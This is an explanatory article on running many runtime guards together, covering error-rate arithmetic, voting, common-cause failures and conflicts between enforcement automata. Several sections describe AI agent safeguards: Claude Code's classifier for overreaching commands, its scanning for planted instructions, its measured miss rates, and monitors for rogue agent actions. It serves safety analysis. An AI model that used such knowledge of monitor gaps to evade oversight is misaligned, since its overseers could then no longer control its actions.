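# Many runtime guards on one system: false alarms, conflicting actions and gaps

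## Runtime guards and the ways they are combined

A runtime guard is a component that watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm, blocks an action or changes it. Unlike tests and design reviews, it works after the system has gone into service. Hospitals, chemical plants and, more recently, AI agents run many guards at once. Designers usually specify and test each guard alone, so the effects of running them together tend to appear only in use.

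A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit, for example, measures heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and staff set an upper and a lower limit for each. When a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds, the monitor sounds a tone or shows a message, and a nurse has to go and look.

A chemical plant often has two guards against the same hazard. When the liquid in a tank rises to a certain level, for example, an alarm alerts the operator, who can close a valve and keep production going. If the operator does nothing and the liquid keeps rising, an automatic device called a trip shuts the process down. Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, describes this as the typical design assumption, but adds that engineers often set the alarm so close to the trip that the operator has very little chance to respond.

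An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two guards on its programming agent, Claude Code. One is a classifier, also a language model, that checks risky commands before they run and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) and it tries to delete the copies on a shared server, the classifier blocks the command because the user may have meant only the local ones. The other guard scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions, and adds a warning before the agent reads the content. Researchers often call such guards guardrails. *VEPA* (2026) defines a guardrail as a function that takes each event in the agent's work and returns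 either "allow" or "refuse".

### Alarms and enforcers

An alarm is a signal from a guard that a person should look or act. An enforcer is a guard that blocks, delays, inserts or replaces actions by itself. The bedside monitor raises alarms, while the trip and both Claude Code guards are enforcers. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) makes much the same distinction in the theory of software monitoring, between passive monitors, which only flag violations, and enforcement, which counters incorrect behaviour before it happens.

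An alarm relies on a person to respond, and people are not very reliable. HSE, the British regulator of workplace safety, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, accordingly ranks an automatic high-level shutoff above an operator who closes valves after an alarm, provided the plant designs and maintains the shutoff properly.

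Enforcers have their own drawback, because their mistakes take effect at once. A spurious trip is a shutdown by a protective system when there is no danger. Engineers commonly class it as a safe failure, but Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, point out that shutting down and restarting stress equipment and that restarting has its own hazards. Their clearest example is an airbag that inflates while the car is being driven.

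Some systems switch between human approval and automated decisions. Claude Code by default asks the user to approve commands and file changes, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove inattention, since most requests may well deserve approval. But Anthropic had concluded that people stop reading what they approve, and it built a classifier to decide for them partly for that reason. The classifier returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session.

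### Error rates

The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases on which a guard fires, and the miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous cases on which it doesn't. A nurse or operator who wants to know how likely an alarm is to be right needs the guard's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of dangerous cases among all those the guard examines, so it can't be worked out from the other two rates alone.

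Anthropic found that its classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic and missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The table applies those two rates to an invented workload of 100,000 actions, 500 of them dangerous.

| | Guard fires | Guard stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 415 | 85 | 500 |
| Harmless actions | 398 | 99,102 | 99,500 |
| Total | 813 | 99,187 | 100,000 |

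Precision here is 415 out of 813, or about 51%. If only 50 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, the same error rates would produce about 42 correct alarms and about 400 false ones, and precision would fall to roughly 9%. The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate because it was estimated from only 52 recorded actions, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

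False alarm rates also depend on whether they are counted per action or per run. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an evaluation in which formal monitors, programs that check an agent's recorded actions against precise rules, caught most attacks but fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with a rate of 0.4% per action, because a run contains many actions. A guard that wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions would interrupt about a third of harmless runs with 100 checked actions each, if its mistakes were independent.

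### Patterns of combination

The simplest rule is to act if any guard fires. Claude Code lets users attach their own guards, called hooks, to the agent's commands. All hooks that match a command run in parallel, and according to Anthropic's guide the most restrictive answer applies, so one refusal overrides any number of approvals. Under this rule, a danger gets through only if every guard misses it, but a false alarm from any one guard stops harmless work.

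Acting only if all guards fire has the opposite effect. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* describes a pair of shutdown contacts wired so that both must operate before the process stops. A single faulty contact then can't stop the process unnecessarily, but a fault in either one can prevent a necessary shutdown, which doubles the chance of a dangerous failure.

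Voting lies between these rules. In a k-out-of-n vote, the system acts when at least k of its n guards fire. In the trade-off Lundteigen and Rausand describe, a k-out-of-n group still responds to danger after n − k members fail silently, and it avoids a spurious trip as long as no more than k − 1 members fire wrongly. A one-out-of-three group of detectors tolerates two silent failures but no false signals, while a two-out-of-three group tolerates one of each.

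Some designs add up the guards' scores instead of counting votes, and a single refusal may or may not block the action. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) gives an example with three guards, each of which scores an action from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full approval). If the action needs a total of 2.5, any refusal stops it, because the other two guards can contribute at most 2. If the threshold is 2, two full approvals are enough to override the refusal. Whoever sets the threshold may not notice that they are also deciding whether each guard has a veto.

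Several guards help less when they share a weakness. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several guards fail or fire together, and HSE lists shared power, wiring routes and maintenance procedures among the places to look for such a cause. Foord's example is the 2009 accident at the Sayano–Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia, in which 75 people drowned. Each of the ten turbines had a trip to close its floodgate, but every trip needed electricity, so all the gates stayed open when the power failed.

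In a cascade, a later guard examines only the cases that an earlier one flagged. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a quick yes or no. The second stage then reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. The first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%, while the two together had a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can clear false alarms but cannot catch anything the first missed. Running both stages on every action and requiring both to flag it would give the same result, but the cascade takes less computation because the slow stage handles only a small part of the traffic. The two stages receive identical input apart from the final instruction, so it is risky to treat their errors as independent.

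The remaining pattern is a chain, in which each guard may alter what the next one receives. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel*, a manual for software that places guards around language models, advises running guards in sequence when they modify the input, because in parallel the result can depend on which finishes first. Running them in sequence removes that problem, but a later guard can still change an action that an earlier one has approved. In Besanson's example, an agent proposes a purchase, and a data-quality guard replaces a corrupted unit price with a trusted one, which changes both the quantity and the total value of the order. If a spending guard has already approved the original order, that approval does not cover the revised one.

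### Four problems

Four problems recur when guards accumulate.

1. False alarms add up, because each new guard brings its own mistakes. By Lundteigen and Rausand's formula, three identical detectors, any one of which can shut down a plant, cause three times as many spurious trips through internal faults as a single detector does.
2. People exposed to many alarms that need no action respond more slowly, more rarely or less carefully, which is alarm fatigue. Foord describes operators who press "acknowledge all" or stuff a sock into the alarm horn.
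3. Corrective actions can contradict each other, a form of interference, the general name for cases in which guards that each work alone fail to do so when run together. If two Claude Code hooks rewrite the same command, the last to finish takes effect, and the order of finishing is unpredictable.
4. Some dangers fall into a coverage gap, meaning that no guard in the set is able to recognise them. At the Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, the high-level alarm on a column was set below the normal start-up level and so, as Foord notes, could not detect an abnormal one.

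Adding more guards of the same kinds does not close a coverage gap. Besanson tested this by injecting two types of defect that none of the combined guards covered, and both went undetected. Alarm fatigue can also come from too many alarms, not only from false ones. Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing* describes a plant upset that produced 30 to 70 alarms a minute. No operator could have worked through them at that rate, even if every one had been correct.

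### Why guards multiply

People often add a guard because it is the cheapest way to deal with a problem they have just found. Chemical Processing's *Distributed Control Systems* describes how teams studying plant hazards added alarms to deal with deficiencies in the design. Each alarm had once needed its own lamp and wiring, but with computer control it only had to be configured, and a plant might go from 150 physical alarms to 14,000 in software. Managers then balked at paying to redesign a system they had already paid for.

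Separate responsibilities have a similar effect. The three guards that Besanson combines cover an agent's authority to act, the organisation's budget and the quality of the evidence, and they were designed separately at first. In Claude Code, users, projects and organisations can each set rules, and a refusal rule at any of these levels overrides a hook that returns "allow". This is sensible for security, but it means that a restriction anyone adds can be lifted only by finding whoever imposed it.

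Removing a guard is harder to justify than adding one. A guard added after an incident has an obvious purpose, and if it never fires, it may be useless or the danger may be rare. Anyone who removes it takes the blame if the incident happens again, and gets little credit for fewer alarms. Lingard, in *What is safety clutter, really?*, found construction firms reluctant to drop safety measures even where they worried that their systems had become bloated.

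HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should be useful and have a defined response, which would rule out any alarm that calls for no action. Foord cites a 1997 survey of plants which found that sites very rarely had a written response to every alarm; the exception was a nuclear power station. The number of alarms does not have to grow. Foord says that nuclear submarines have only about 30, all for conditions that could kill someone or sink the vessel, and that their crews treat thousands of other deviations only as warnings.

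### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these problems comes from several fields and takes different forms. Calculations give the error rates of a combination of guards, assuming that each guard's error rates and the links between their errors are known. Proofs and exhaustive computer checks can show that a set of enforcers never produces a forbidden result within a model, or find a case in which it does, but they cannot show that the model fits the real system. In simulations, researchers run an AI agent under several guards on tasks they chose and record what it does when the guards block it.

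Experiments can isolate the effect of frequent or unreliable alarms on how people respond. Operating records from hospitals and process plants show how many alarms staff face and how many of those needed action. Finding out whether fewer alarms would help requires field trials, which change the alarms and compare the results. Accident reports trace how guards failed together in a particular case but provide little evidence of how often that happens. Measurements of the filters on deployed AI models give the error rates of real products, but only for the inputs that the testers tried.

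## Calculations of how false alarms and misses combine

A combined false alarm rate is easiest to work out when one guard is enough to stop the work and the guards' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. If each guard fires on a share p of harmless cases, it stays silent on a share 1 − p, and n guards all stay silent on a share (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one of them therefore fires on a share of

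1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If twenty guards each have a 1% false alarm rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm on a harmless case is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. With five guards it is 4.9%, and with a hundred it is 63%. Adding up the twenty rates gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts a case more than once when several guards fire on it.

### Limits without independence

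Real guards often share inputs, software or training data, so their errors may well be linked. However they are linked, the combined false-alarm rate is at least the highest rate of any single guard, because all of that guard's false alarms count toward the total, and at most the sum of all the rates. For twenty guards with a 1% rate each, the combined rate is 1% if they all fire on the same harmless cases, 20% if no two fire on the same case, and otherwise somewhere in between.

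Positive correlation, in which guards tend to fire together, lowers the combined false alarm rate from 18.2%, the figure for independent guards, towards 1%. If half of each guard's false alarms come from one shared cause, such as an unusual file format that sets off all twenty, and the rest are independent, the combined rate is about 10%. Negative correlation can raise the rate, but only to 20%, so independence is close to the worst case for false alarms.

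Assuming that guards err independently is dangerously optimistic about misses. Two guards that look for the same danger and each miss 10% of cases will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same cases. If the guards' errors are positively correlated, a designer who assumes independence will overestimate false alarms and underestimate misses.

Voting changes both the false alarm rate and the miss rate. The table gives the results for three guards that look for the same danger, assuming that their errors are independent and that each has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%.

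| Rule for acting | Combined false alarm rate | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one guard fires | 2.97% | 0.1% |
| At least two fire | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three fire | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

Two-out-of-three voting produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single guard, but only because the guards make different mistakes. If all three always made the same mistakes, every row of the table would show 1% and 10%.

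Voting also makes sense only for guards that check for the same danger. If one guard checks spending and another checks for leaked passwords, a vote between them would block almost nothing, because usually only one can detect the problem. Adding the password guard does not lower the miss rate on spending, but its false alarms still add to the total.

### Many checks over time

The same formula applies to one guard that checks many actions. At the Claude Code classifier's rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 200 independent harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Five such guards side by side would raise the chance to 98%. To keep it at 5% over 200 actions, a single guard would need a false alarm rate of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900 harmless actions.

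But actions within a run are seldom independent. An agent may run the same kind of harmless command fifty times, and a guard that wrongly flags it once will probably do so again. The average is still 0.8 false alarms per run of 200 actions, but the false alarms cluster, so fewer runs have any and some have many. Claude Code has a limit of three refusals in a row. If errors were independent, false alarms alone would reach that limit in about one run in 80,000. With repeated commands it could happen far more often, but the 0.4% false-alarm rate isn't enough to calculate how often.

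### When danger is rare

A guard's precision follows from three numbers. If b is the base rate, d the share of dangerous cases the guard catches and f its false alarm rate, then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and a guard catches 95% of dangerous cases with a false alarm rate of 1%. Among a million cases, 100 are dangerous and the guard catches 95 of them. It also fires on 1% of the 999,900 harmless cases, which is 9,999 false alarms. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

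A better detection rate would hardly help, since catching all 100 dangerous cases would raise precision only to 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to nearly 9%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500, which is roughly the base rate.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive test. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations that recorded a million log entries a day and suffered two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries. Only two entries in 100,000 were therefore related to an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one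 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be correct.

Axelsson grouped the log entries into 100,000 events a day, so a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100 false alarms daily. A determined person could perhaps work through that many, but at most two alarms in 102 would be real, and Axelsson expected people to stop caring. In published tests, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than Axelsson's requirement, though a few came close to meeting it. Those products are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log entries without a matching rise in attacks.

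The base rate chosen for a test affects a guard's precision, which is the share of its alerts that are correct. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors for AI agents on a test set in which 8.1% of cases involved rogue behaviour. LLMJudge caught 95.4% of those cases with a false alarm rate of 5.6%, which gave it a precision of 60%. StaticGuard caught 86%, but its false alarm rate was 78% and its precision only 8.9%, barely above the 8.1% expected from picking cases at random. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, but that seems high for ordinary use. If one case in 1,000 were rogue, LLMJudge's precision would fall to about 1.7%, and at one in 10,000 it would be below 0.2%.

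Adding guards can leave precision almost unchanged. Suppose a system has twenty guards, each for a different danger that is present in one case in 10,000, with the error rates used above. Correct alarms increase along with false alarms, so precision stays near 1%, although false alarms rise from about 10,000 to about 182,000 per million cases. If the nineteen added guards are for dangers that practically never occur, false alarms rise just as much but correct alarms stay at 95, so only about one alarm in 1,900 is correct. Adding guards for increasingly unlikely dangers therefore tends to lower precision.

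### Sharing a fixed number of false alarms

Designers can add guards without adding false alarms by making each guard harder to set off. Many guards compute a score for each case and fire when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms, but the guard then misses more of the dangerous cases.

When several guards share a limit on false alarms, each catches fewer dangerous cases than it would with the whole limit to itself. Suppose, in a simple model, that harmless cases have normally distributed scores and that dangerous cases have the same distribution shifted up by three standard deviations. To keep its false alarm rate to 1%, a single guard needs a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. That is 0.67 below the dangerous average, so the guard catches 75% of dangerous cases. If ten guards for ten different dangers must together stay within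 the same 1%, each can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.1%. Their thresholds rise to 3.09, just above the dangerous average, and each guard catches about 46% of the cases it is meant to detect.

| Guards sharing a 1% false alarm rate | Rate allowed to each | Threshold, in standard deviations | Share of its own danger each guard catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 66% |
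| 5 | 0.2% | 2.88 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% |

Ten guards may still be better than one. If all ten dangers are equally common, the single guard catches 75% of a tenth of the dangerous cases, or 7.5% overall, while the ten together catch 46%. But if the original danger accounts for more than about 62% of dangerous cases, the ten guards catch fewer cases than the single guard. Splitting the allowance equally is then a poor choice, and the guard for the common danger should get most of it. A guard for a danger that is rare but much more harmful than the others should also get most of the allowance.

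The other option is to build better guards. For each of the ten to catch 75% of dangerous cases at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the gap between harmless and dangerous scores would have to grow from 3 to about 3.8 standard deviations. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, and real scores may include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. A false alarm rate this low is also harder to measure, since the guard would fire only about ten times on 10,000 harmless cases.

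Two guards that look for the same danger can avoid this trade-off by adding their scores. If their random errors are independent, the gap between the totals for harmless and dangerous cases grows to 4.2 standard deviations, and the pair catches 97% of dangerous cases with a 1% false alarm rate.

### Voting in safety instrumented systems

Process plants have relied on duplicated guards for decades, and engineers have standard formulas for them. In *Safety Instrumented Systems*, Lundteigen (2026) describes a safety instrumented system as one that uses electrical, electronic or programmable technology to detect hazardous events and bring a plant to a safe state or keep it there. It usually consists of sensors, a controller and devices such as shutdown valves. In *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) explains the two main standards, both from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC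 61508, first published in 1998, is a general framework that manufacturers use to certify equipment, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industry.

The formulas deal with broken equipment, whereas the error rates above are for working guards. A shutdown valve may sit open for years, and if it sticks, nobody will know until someone tests it or it has to close. The usual measure is the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when a dangerous situation requires it. IEC 61508 divides this into four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. Level 1 allows a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and level 4 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

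Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives the approximate formulas from two quantities: λ, the rate at which a device develops hidden dangerous faults, and τ, the time between tests. The chance that a single device has failed grows from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next, so it averages λτ/2. A one-out-of-two pair fails only if both devices have failed. The chance of that at time t after a test is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. A two-out-of-two pair fails if either device has failed, which doubles the single-device average to λτ. A two-out-of-three group fails if any two devices have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times (λτ)²/3, or (λτ)².

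*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the matching formulas for spurious trips. If s is the rate at which one device triggers by mistake, a one-out-of-two pair trips at a rate of 2s, because either device alone can cause a trip. A two-out-of-two pair trips only if the second device triggers while the first is still awaiting repair, which happens at a rate of 2s × sr if a repair takes time r.

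| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | λτ/2 | s |
| 1-out-of-2 | (λτ)²/3 | 2s |
| 2-out-of-2 | λτ | 2s²r |
| 2-out-of-3 | (λτ)² | 6s²r |

These formulas assume that the devices are identical and independent, that they are all tested at the same time, and that repairs are perfect. They also assume that λτ is small, which it usually is. For example, with a typical rate of one hidden fault per million hours and a test every year, λτ is 0.00876.

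### Common causes and the beta factor

Independence is the weakest of those assumptions. Engineers usually correct the independence assumption with the beta factor, β, the share of a device's failures that come from a cause affecting all the devices in the group. The calculation treats the shared cause as one extra device whose failure disables the whole group. For a one-out-of-two pair or a two-out-of-three group, the correction replaces λ with (1 − β)λ and adds βλτ/2. For spurious trips in the groups that need two signals, it replaces s with (1 − β)s and adds βs.

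The next table assumes one hidden dangerous fault per million hours, one spurious signal per 100,000 hours, a yearly test, a repair time of 24 hours and a β of 10%.

| Voting | Failure on demand, independent | Failure on demand, β = 10% | Time between trips, independent | Time between trips, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | 1 in 228 | 1 in 228 | 11 years | 11 years |
| 1-out-of-2 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 5.7 years | 5.7 years |
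| 2-out-of-2 | 1 in 114 | 1 in 114 | 24,000 years | 114 years |
| 2-out-of-3 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 7,900 years | 113 years |

The one-out-of-two pair falls within safety integrity level 3 when common causes are included, but seems to fall within level 4 without them. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* attributes about 87% of the two-out-of-three group's failure probability to common causes. Once common causes dominate, a third or fourth identical device lowers the failure probability very little.

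The table also shows that two-out-of-three voting protects almost as well as one-out-of-two and causes about a twentieth as many spurious trips. A plant would have about 17 spurious trips a year with a hundred one-out-of-two pairs, and about one with a hundred two-out-of-three groups.

Common causes may make a part that looks well protected by redundancy the main source of failure in a shutdown function. Lundteigen gives an example with three sensors under two-out-of-three voting, one controller and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. Without common causes, the function fails on about 0.07% of demands, and the single controller contributes more than half of that. With a β of 5% for the sensors and 10% for the valves, the function fails on about 0.22% of demands, and shared failures of the two valves contribute more than half.

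Lundteigen separates the root cause of a failure shared by several devices from the coupling factor, the reason it reached more than one. Two pressure sensors may both give wrong readings because of an error in a calibration procedure, which is the root cause. The coupling factor is that technicians used the same procedure on both. Two valves may both freeze because water gets into a badly designed actuator, the part that moves the valve, and the coupling factor is that the plant ordered both to the same specification. Separate systems can also be linked this way if they use the same type of valve or the same maintenance staff. Lundteigen's remedy is diversity, such as backing up an electronic shutdown system with a mechanical relief valve.

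The λτ formulas do not apply directly to software guards such as AI classifiers, because a classifier can miss a dangerous command while working exactly as built, and a yearly test will not restore it to an error-free state. The lesson about shared causes still applies. A second copy of the same classifier may add no protection, because it is likely to miss the same commands.

### Spurious trips

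IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable spurious trip rate for each safety function. According to Ye, engineers often overlook this requirement because they focus on failure on demand, and neither standard provides a formula for the trip rate. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events that engineers tend to confuse. A spurious operation is one device acting without cause, a spurious trip is the whole safety function doing so, and a spurious shutdown is the process stopping. One sensor in a two-out-of-three group can operate spuriously without causing a trip. A process can also shut down without any fault in the safety system, for example because a pump breaks.

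Besides faulty devices, Lundteigen and Rausand list false demands as a source of spurious trips. In a false demand, the devices work properly but respond to something harmless. For example, a flame detector may respond to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame. Voting may do little to prevent these trips, because all three detectors can detect the same flame. The trip intervals of more than a century in the table are too optimistic because they leave out false demands.

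Safety features can cause trips. Many systems shut the plant down when they lose power or when a self-test finds a broken sensor, on the principle that the plant should not run unprotected. Ye's formulas account for these trips by adding the rate of detected dangerous faults to s. Better self-tests detect faults that would otherwise stay hidden, which makes the system less likely to fail on demand but can make it trip more often.

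The published formulas do not fully agree. Ye found an error in the formula for two-out-of-four voting in a technical report by the automation society ISA, and *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) identifies further weaknesses and proposes replacements. Designers have checklists for estimating β for dangerous failures, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that these checklists may not suit spurious failures. A stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early, so the two kinds of failure may have different shared causes and need different values of β.

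### Real dependence and human reactions

The engineer supplies β, so no calculation can show how strongly real guards depend on each other. Because common-cause failures are rare, its value often rests on expert judgement. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) checked such values against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, sorting the failures into independent and shared ones. For seven groups of equipment, they estimated β at 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook.

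For gas detectors, the suggested β rose from 7% to 15%. In the two-out-of-three example above, that change would nearly double the probability of failure on demand, from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 1,400. Checklists may underestimate β. One that Lundteigen reproduces, adapted from a machinery standard, awards points for measures such as separate cables and different technologies, and the highest β it gives, for designs with the worst score, is 10%. All seven field values were higher than that, although they came from offshore platforms rather than machinery. Averages can also mislead, because Hauge and colleagues found no shared failures for some types of equipment at some installations and a great many at others.

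The formulas also depend on people leaving the guards switched on and acting on their alarms. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could cope if about half of the alarms were false, but noted that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. Axelsson also noted that studies of plant operators suggested most operators would stop trusting the system well before that point.

Ye warns that operators who no longer trust a safety function may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Even a short bypass can cancel the benefit of duplicating the device. The one-out-of-two pair in the example fails on about 1 demand in 2,200 when β is 10%. If operators bypassed it for 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year, because of spurious trips, it would fail on about 1 demand in 96, which is worse than a single device that nobody bypasses.

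## Proofs and model checks of guards that change what a system does

Two guards can both recognise a danger and respond correctly but still cause a failure, because one response makes the other impossible. Error rates do not reveal this problem. Computer scientists study it by describing each guard as a simple abstract machine and proving what a set of these machines can do, or by having a program search every sequence of events that a model allows.

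### Guards as abstract machines

The simplest guards enforce a rule by stopping the program. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider described monitors that sit between an untrusted program and the computer it runs on. They check each action before it takes effect and end the program if the action would break a rule. The decision can depend on everything the program has done so far, so a monitor can enforce a rule such as "send nothing over the network after reading a private file".

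Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, extended this idea by treating a guard as an editor of the program's stream of actions. They defined four kinds of guard. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, much like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue, and an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all of these things. In its usual definition, it has a set of states and a rule of the form

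δ(q, a) = (q′, s)

Here q is the guard's current state, a is the action the program is about to take, q′ is the guard's next state and s is the sequence of actions that is carried out. If s is just a, the guard lets the action through. If s is empty, the guard suppresses the action, and if s is "b, a", it inserts b before a.

Ligatti and colleagues call a guard sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Roughly, an unsound guard misses violations, and a guard that isn't transparent raises false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks everything is sound. Transparency can be strict or loose. A program that waits for a reply after each action needs a guard that passes every valid action immediately. For other programs, it may be enough for the edited run to have the same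 effect, for example by closing a file once when the program asked to close it twice.

Halting the program is enough to enforce a safety property, which is a rule that no later action can repair once the program has broken it, such as a ban on opening a certain file. Other rules need more than halting. For example, a program may have to release any resource within ten steps of acquiring it. If a guard halts the program after ten steps, the program still holds the resource, and the run has broken the rule. A guard that can insert actions releases the resource itself.

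This extra power also gives the guard's author more decisions to make. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* notes that anyone writing an edit automaton must work out how to correct each violation as well as which rule to enforce. There may be several valid corrections, and *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) reports finding nothing in the literature on how to choose the best one. Two people writing guards separately may therefore choose corrections that conflict.

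### Why correct guards may not combine

*Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty, Pradhan, Roop and colleagues, 2021) examined whether several guards, each built for one rule, can do the work of a single guard built for all of them. Separate guards are convenient because new rules tend to be added as a system gains features. Each guard releases the longest opening part of the event stream that satisfies its rule and stores the rest until more events arrive, without inserting any events of its own. The rules are regular properties, which a machine with a finite number of states can check.

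Two such guards can work as designed and still break each other's rules. Suppose a pairs guard requires the total number of released events to be even, and a threes guard requires it to be a multiple of three. The program sends four events. If the pairs guard comes first, it passes on all four, and the threes guard releases three and stores the last, which breaks the pairs rule. If the threes guard comes first, the system releases two events, which breaks the threes rule.

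Running the guards in parallel helps only if the system merges their outputs correctly. The table shows how many events have gone out at each point under four arrangements.

| Events sent | Series, pairs first | Series, threes first | Parallel, release what both outputs share | Parallel, release only when both outputs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
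| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Only the last arrangement obeys both rules throughout. Pinisetty and colleagues proved that it gives the same result as a single combined guard for any two regular properties, whereas running guards in series does not work in general.

Guards in series do work for some kinds of rule. If the earlier guard enforces a safety property, the later one can enforce any regular property. Every opening part of a safe run is also safe, so the later guard cannot break the earlier rule by holding events back. The order matters, however. Suppose the rules are "at most three events" and "an even number of events", and the program again sends four. With the limit first, three events reach the pairs guard and two go out, which satisfies both rules. With the pairs guard first, all four reach the limit guard, which releases three and so breaks the even-number rule.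 Pinisetty and colleagues also proved that either order works for two co-safety properties, which are rules that no later event can break once the run has satisfied them.

The parallel scheme that always works can be slow. In the example, it holds back up to five events while it waits for the sixth. If one rule required an even number of events and the other an odd number, the scheme would never release anything, but it would still count as sound and transparent because no run could satisfy both rules.

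### Two guards on one media player

Guards that insert actions can interfere more directly. Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, studied guards that correct Android apps when they misuse the phone's resources. For example, Android advises developers that an app should release a media player it has created, and stop one it has started, when the user leaves the screen. Android signals this with an event called onStop.

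The release guard keeps track of whether the app has a player. If onStop arrives while the app still has one, the guard inserts a release command before it. The stop guard likewise inserts a stop command if the player is still running. Each guard works on its own, but when both react to the same onStop event, the outcome depends on which goes first. Stopping the player and then releasing it causes no trouble, but if the release guard goes first, the stop command fails because a released player doesn't accept it, and the app crashes.

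To find such conflicts in advance, Riganelli and colleagues turned each guard into a machine that emits its actions one at a time, because a real system may interrupt a sequence of actions that a guard inserts. They combined the guards into one machine and connected it to models of an app's life cycle and of the commands each resource accepts. Another component generated every possible sequence of events. They then used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach, to look for any run that broke a rule or got stuck.

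The team wrote 25 guards for 10 Android interfaces, based on recommendations in the Android documentation. The model checker found interference on five of the ten: the camera, the media player, the media recorder, the component that encodes and decodes media, and a drawing surface. When the researchers installed the conflicting guards on a real device and ran a test that reproduced an app's misuse of the resource, the app crashed in every case.

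In each of the five sets with conflicts, one guard releases the whole resource while another performs a smaller clean-up step on it, such as stopping playback or unlocking a drawing area. None of the five sets without conflicts contains a release command, although one of them, the Bluetooth set, has a guard that switches the adapter off. Designers could therefore look first at guards that close something other guards still need.

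Riganelli and colleagues chose interfaces with several rules each, and their tests provoked the misuse deliberately, so the high proportion they found, half of the interfaces, is not an estimate of how often users would see a crash. The guards were also fairly simple, and more elaborate ones might conflict more often. The study does show that guards can make matters worse, since an app that forgets to release a player may only waste resources, whereas the two guards together crash it.

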